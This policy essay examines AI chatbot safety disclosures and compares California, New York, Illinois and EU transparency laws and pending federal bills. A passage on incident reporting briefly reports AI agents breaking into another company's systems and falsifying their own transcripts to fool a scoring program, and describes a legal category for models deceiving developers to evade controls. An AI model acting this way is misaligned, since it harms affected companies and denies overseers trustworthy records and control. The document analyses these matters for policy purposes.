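The senators' comparison with nutrition labels fails mainly because chatbot companies have no agreed unit of measurement. A gram of salt is the same in every brand of soup, but each chatbot company measures compliance with its own rules. Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time, as OpenAI warns about its mental health measurements.

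Chatbot companies have no standard unit for reporting failures, comparable to the serving on a food label. US rules base the serving on how much people customarily eat, so a manufacturer can't halve the calories on the label by halving the portion. A chatbot company can choose to report failures per response, conversation, user or week, and a rate per message will nearly always look smallest. For example, OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages.

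The US Food and Drug Administration can check a food's calorie label by testing the food, and treats it as mislabelled if it contains more than 120% of the calories stated. But outsiders can't measure how often ChatGPT fails in real use, because the conversations are private.

A crash test is a closer comparison, and Torney used it too. Testers drive every car into the same barrier, and buyers can compare the results without understanding the engineering. The equivalent for chatbots would be a fixed set of long conversations with simulated teenagers, run by an outsider and scored the same way for ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, an open test designed with more than 80 licensed experts, might provide some of the material, but competitors may not want OpenAI to define good behaviour. The tester would also need to keep some conversations private and repeat the test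 whenever a product changed.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

Research on other products shows that disclosure can work, though often by changing what sellers do. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that after Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

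Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the hospital data behind the last finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found no evidence that the grades reduced illness. They attributed the apparent effect to a salmonella outbreak across southern California that had raised admissions before the grades began. Better scores and more responsive customers are therefore not enough to show that people became safer.

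Restaurant grades also had advantages that system cards lack. Diners saw a single letter at the door while deciding where to eat, and could often walk to another restaurant. Families rarely see a system card when a child opens an account, and the child may choose the chatbot because their friends use it.

Very few people read documents that take effort to find. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked shoppers on software companies' websites and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Parents may care more about suicide risk than shoppers do about licence terms, but a two-hundred-page system card is also much harder to read.

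Disclosure can help even people who never read it. Food labels, for example, can lead manufacturers to change their recipes, which helps every customer. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*. Labelling was associated with about 7% fewer calories in what consumers chose or ate, and with 64% less artificial trans fat in manufacturers' products. Lawsuits, local bans and other pressures probably account for part of the fall in trans fat.

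Sellers can also improve their figures without improving the product. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) examined public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania and found that providers responded partly by selecting healthier patients, and that outcomes became worse for sicker ones. A chatbot company graded on hotline referrals could include a hotline number in its reply to every sad message, which might teach teenagers to ignore it. If the grade covered only accounts identified as teenagers', a weak age check might even improve the score, because children who had registered as adults would be left out.

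In their 2014 review of this kind of research, *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman concluded that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a significant effect on those who provide it, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with a beneficial effect on the provider. When it published its distress figures, it also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. But it faced lawsuits and bad publicity at the time, so the decision to publish may have had little to do with the new tests.

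Some disclosures are also too vague to put pressure on a company. On the day of the institute's report, OpenAI published *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* along with its first figures on teenage use. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight, The Straits Times reports. The average is reassuring about the typical teenager but not about the heaviest users, and 2% of ten million teenagers would be 200,000. In nearly half the conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. This partly meets Torney's request for figures on how often users heed warnings, but some of those users would have stopped anyway. OpenAI would need to compare them with similar users who got no reminder.

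### Can others read the reports for families?

The most plausible way for a system card to help parents is for consumer groups, journalists and schools to read it closely on their behalf, as analysts do with company accounts for most investors. This has already happened to some extent. Journalists turned OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people within days, and the Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT's behaviour with OpenAI's published rules for under-18s.

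Those rules may have been more useful to the institute than test scores, because OpenAI had already accepted them as a standard. For example, OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would not imply that it had feelings. When the chatbot told testers "I'm concerned about you", OpenAI could not easily argue that the institute had invented the requirement.

But intermediaries reach families late and can't cover everything. ChatGPT for Teens had been available for 50 days when the institute published its assessment. A family that read OpenAI's announcement in August would have learned about the new alerts but not about the problems with them. Intermediaries also tend to concentrate on popular products, and they have less information when a company won't cooperate. A teenager using a small companion app may get no help from the company's disclosures or from anyone who reads them.

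Intermediaries also have to simplify. The label "unacceptable risk" is easy for a parent to understand, but it leaves out that ChatGPT usually refused to give dangerous instructions. A parent whose child would otherwise use a worse chatbot needs a comparison between products, which a warning about one of them doesn't provide.

Schools are in a better position than most families because they can ask for information before signing a contract. A school could require the supplier to report how often alerts fail, how long they take and which changes will trigger a new test, and could refuse to renew if the supplier didn't comply. Parents using a free account have no such leverage. No study appears to have measured whether any chatbot's safety disclosure led families to choose a different product or supervise its use differently.

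## What do governments require, and how do they use the reports?

Governments can fine an AI supplier that reports badly. As of December 2026, two laws on safety reports are in force: California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has not passed an equivalent law, though its members have drafted several bills.

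The three state laws concentrate on catastrophes. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Encouraging a child to stop eating is none of these, so a developer can comply with SB 53 without testing whether its model encourages eating disorders.

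The state laws also cover few companies. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Character.AI and Luka are almost certainly too small. California addressed companion chatbots in a separate law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Its requirements include independent child safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Those audits may do more than the frontier laws to address the harms described in the senators' letters.

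The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than California's. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public health and fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to comply with the Act in some other way.

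### The four sets of rules compared

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law than the first version was, but it gives developers much less time to report incidents than California does, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits. Illinois requires an annual outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

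| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger for a report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Much as in California, for models developed or operated in New York | As in California | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market |
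| Deadline | By deployment | By deployment | Before deployment | By market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Content | Uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | Much as in California | Much as in California | Full risk assessment, tests, safeguards and reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| Main reader | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where it helps to manage the risk |
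| Incident report | To the state within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours | To the state within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Updates | New report after a substantial modification; yearly review of the safety framework | Much as in California | Much as in California | When a change undermines the earlier reasoning, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
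| Redaction | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | The AI Office sees the full report; the public summary can omit sensitive material |
| Outside evaluators | The developer discloses how far it used them | Much as in California | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | External testing, with exceptions |
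| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 requires little detail. A large developer must summarise its assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to name the checkpoint, report the number of attempts or explain the scoring rule. Developers can use a system card as their transparency report, and the law encourages best practice without requiring it. Anthropic's two-hundred-page cards and another developer's two-page summary could therefore both comply.

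SB 53 makes a bigger difference to timing. A delay of 42 days, like the one for Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law if the model passed the computing threshold. OpenAI said it published no card for GPT-4.1 because the model wasn't at the frontier. That reason would also fail for any model above the threshold, because the law doesn't exempt developers that already sell a better one. But a model trained with less computing power may fall outside the law however many people use it. Developers seldom publish their computing totals, so outsiders can't easily tell which models should have a report. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

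California and the EU differ far more in their fines than in what they require. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. California's law, SB 53, also requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report, but it sets civil penalties only for large developers.

The ban on false statements may matter more to evaluators than the list of required contents. Under SB 53, a developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Before 2026, a misleading system card mainly hurt a company's reputation. Now the attorney general can sue the company, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

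### One release under all four laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and gives selected customers a preview of a new model on 1 February 2027, when all three state laws are in force. It launches the model publicly 30 days later, loosens a filter on day 60 and discovers a serious incident on day 90.

| Day | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 0: limited preview | A public report, unless the preview is mainly for developing or evaluating the model | A full report to the AI Office, if the preview reaches the EU market |
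| 30: public launch | Nothing new if the model is the same and already has a report | Nothing new if the preview already counted as market launch |
| 60: looser filter | Probably nothing | An updated report before the change, if it undermines the earlier case for safety |
| 90: incident found | A report by day 93 in New York and Illinois and day 105 in California, if the incident qualifies | A report between day 92 and day 105, depending on the harm |

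Under SB 53, a preview counts as deployment if it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that gets early access so its programmers can work faster is using the model, while a security firm looking for flaws is evaluating it. Many previews serve both purposes, and the developer makes the first judgement about which is primary. Google would have struggled to use this exception for its public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

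The looser filter falls into the largest gap in the rules. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but doesn't define the term. The developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides which versions qualify. So California lets companies decide which changes are major, which was one of the senators' complaints, but it makes them publish their criteria and fines them if they ignore them. A filter is also separate from the model, so a developer could argue that it hasn't modified the model. The old report would then stay online with an outdated description of the safeguards. The attorney general might call that misleading, but no court has ruled on the question.

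The EU code provides a better check on developers' decisions about which changes to report. A signatory must update its report when a change to the model's abilities or use materially undermines its stated reasons for accepting the risk. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must update the report before making the change. The developer still makes the initial judgement, but the AI Office has the original report and can challenge that judgement.

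The developer's reporting duties on day 90 depend heavily on what happened. If one of the model's agents broke into another company's systems and injured nobody, this would be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, and the developer would have five days to report it. It might not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. The law defines four kinds, and three of them require death, injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

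Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. A lawyer could perhaps argue that the breach falls under the definition's fourth category, since some agents falsified their own transcripts. But METR found that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, and a company could reasonably claim that this did not meet the legal test.

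If the incident were instead the suicide of a teenager who had talked to the model for months, the state frontier laws would probably require nothing, because the model would have stayed under its developer's control and harmed a single person. Under the EU code, a developer with good reason to suspect that its model contributed to the death has ten days to tell the AI Office.

None of these incident rules requires the developer to tell the public or outside evaluators. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and New York keeps them confidential, according to PolicyRisk. An evaluator could therefore be testing a model without knowing about an incident that several governments had been studying for a week. From 2027, California must produce an annual summary of incidents, but the details will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may show a trend without identifying which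 model needs testing.

Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Volunteers who found suspicious agents on an abandoned website could report them this way. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### How officials have used the reports

The clearest test of SB 53 so far came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and its published framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with that rating. OpenAI disputed the allegation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously over long periods.

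The Midas Project needed no special access to make this complaint. It found an apparent mismatch by comparing the system card with the framework, which is the kind of outside check the senators hoped for. But the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own rule. If companies can be fined for breaking clear commitments but not for making vague ones, their lawyers have good reason to prefer vague ones. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over this or any other release.

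The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It has not announced a formal demand of this kind under the AI Act, though its staff may well have privately questioned developers that signed the code of practice. Under the code, staff receive full reports they can ask about, which California's officials don't automatically get.

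The Digital Services Act, a different European law that covers large online platforms, provides a better example. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether X had done a risk assessment and submitted it before adding Grok's features. When a law requires a report before launch, officials can act if it is missing, without first proving that the product is unsafe.

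Members of Congress have mainly used disclosures to ask for more disclosure, as Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley did after the Hugging Face breach. Democrats may soon have more power to insist, because they won both chambers in November's elections and committees can compel answers by subpoena. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats' oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

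The US government also reviews some models before release, under a framework it has not published. These reviews may give officials better information than any system card contains. But outsiders can't tell what a company has to submit, who reads it or what result would stop a launch. If officials don't object to a release, outsiders also can't tell whether they found the model safe, ran out of time or never tested it. The administration could publish the procedure and still keep the results secret, as California does with incident reports.

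### The senators' bill and its rivals

On 24 September 2026, nine months after their letters, Schatz, Britt, Lankford and Coons introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, it would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous behaviour. It would cover closed models and open-source ones, which anyone can download. Companies would have to update their disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the rules.

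These subjects are much closer to those in the December letters than SB 53's are, because they include children and personal data. How much the bill achieves will depend on which companies it covers and who defines a substantial change under its update rule. Gold describes it as applying to "certain AI companies", and a high revenue threshold would leave out companion apps. If developers define a substantial change, the bill would preserve the problem the senators complained about.

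The bill does not appear to have advanced since September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. If all the Democrats backed the bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate. Two Republicans already sponsor it.

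The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill numbered H.R. 8094, focuses on how companies build their models. It directs the FTC to set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. According to Alston & Bird, companies would also disclose the computing power they used, and the bill creates no penalties beyond those for violating the FTC Act. Anyone who builds on another company's model would have to link to the original disclosures and follow the FTC's rules for any significant changes. This approach could suit companion apps that run on another company's model.

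H.R. 8094 exempts fully open-source models, while the senators' bill covers them. The exemption makes some sense because researchers can test an open model without the developer's help, though they still can't see the developer's own results. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies, so testing before release matters more. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

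Other senators want powers that go well beyond disclosure. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting a safety bill. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that includes a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

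A Reuters report relayed by Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی* describes a bill along these lines. Independent evaluators would periodically examine AI companies and their models. The companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger on the scale of a catastrophic risk under SB 53 would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours after the evaluation. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model, but no agency could suspend a model on its own authority.

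A company that disclosed a serious danger and released the model anyway might have complied fully with the senators' bill, but under a duty of care the same disclosure could become evidence against it. A duty of care would therefore make reports matter more, but also give companies a reason to write less in them. Legislators who wanted both a duty of care and detailed reports would have to require specific contents, so that leaving out a bad result was riskier than reporting it.

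None of these plans became law before the election. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't legally enforceable. An external auditor could still find problems the company missed, but an auditor that reports only to the board would give other evaluators no information.

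### Are transparency rules enough?

Transparency rules are practical partly because they add little work for large developers, which already write safety reports and can use them to comply with SB 53. The rules are also easy to adapt, because legislators don't have to choose tests that may be obsolete within a year. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch", and that was deliberate. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 tried to carry out.

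Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that disclosure produces the evidence needed for better laws. Governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management and letting public bodies verify their claims. The report's contributors have close ties to both government and AI companies. One has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

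Public reports might also encourage companies to compete on safety. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that transparency creates an incentive to "race to the top". This is plausible where buyers can compare products, as large businesses sometimes do, but less so for families, who have no comparable figures to choose by.

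MacKenzie's own organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, doesn't think transparency is sufficient. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 largely supports this. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. SB 53 aims to "trust but verify", but its present powers fall short of that. Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

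Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also found SB 53 limited. It scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a narrow law will score badly against broad principles even if it achieves its own purpose well.

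Illinois requires audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from disclosure to independent verification. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. An auditor with proper access could check assurances that METR had to accept on trust, such as a company's claim that it followed its own testing procedure.

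A compliance audit can't show that a developer's safety procedure was good enough. If the developer sets a threshold too high, an auditor may correctly find that the company applied the threshold as written. Only an outside standard, or an auditor free to criticise the threshold, would reveal the problem. The first audits aren't due until 2028, and there may not be enough qualified people to do them, since a handful of organisations now do most of the serious outside testing.

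Supporters of binding standards want the government to decide what counts as safe enough. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, urged the Senate to let the government set mandatory standards and to require independent audits. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write risk-based standards and that audits check whether developers meet them before release. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and, after the election, its likely chair.

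The main objection to such standards is that nobody yet knows exactly where to set them. Tests of dangerous abilities become obsolete quickly, and a law based on one of today's tests could reward companies for passing it long after it had stopped being informative. This is a good reason not to write a particular score into law, but it is a poor argument against reporting standards, because a regulator can require developers to describe their tests fully without knowing how dangerous a model is. Audits also need less agreement about safety, because the auditor can begin by checking whether the published account is true.

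California itself no longer seems satisfied with disclosure. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Some new proposals call for more disclosure, but on different subjects. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation for companies to reveal how they use AI to develop new models. A system card written for customers may include little about this use of AI, although such use could affect how quickly the next model arrives and how closely people supervise its development.

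### The case for one national rule

AI companies generally prefer one national rule to separate state rules. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to act on national safety regulation before it adjourned. The argument for uniformity is reasonable, because models are sold nationwide and fifty definitions of a frontier model would mostly add legal work.

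The differences between the California, New York and Illinois requirements look manageable so far. One system card could probably satisfy all three states. A developer that met the 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents in New York and Illinois would also meet California's 15-day deadline. It would have to notify four offices, though, because Illinois requires reports to both its emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Compliance would become harder if states began to demand different tests, or if one required a company to publish what another kept confidential.

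California and New York can both accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of their own. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes this for New York. California can accept a federal standard only if it is at least roughly as strict as the state rule. In New York, a company following the federal standard would still have to send the state copies of its reports.

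The main dispute is whether a federal law would set a minimum or a maximum for state rules. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September want a minimum that states can build on. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting her FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that an earlier House draft would instead bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If Congress passed that draft in 2027, it would probably block Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.
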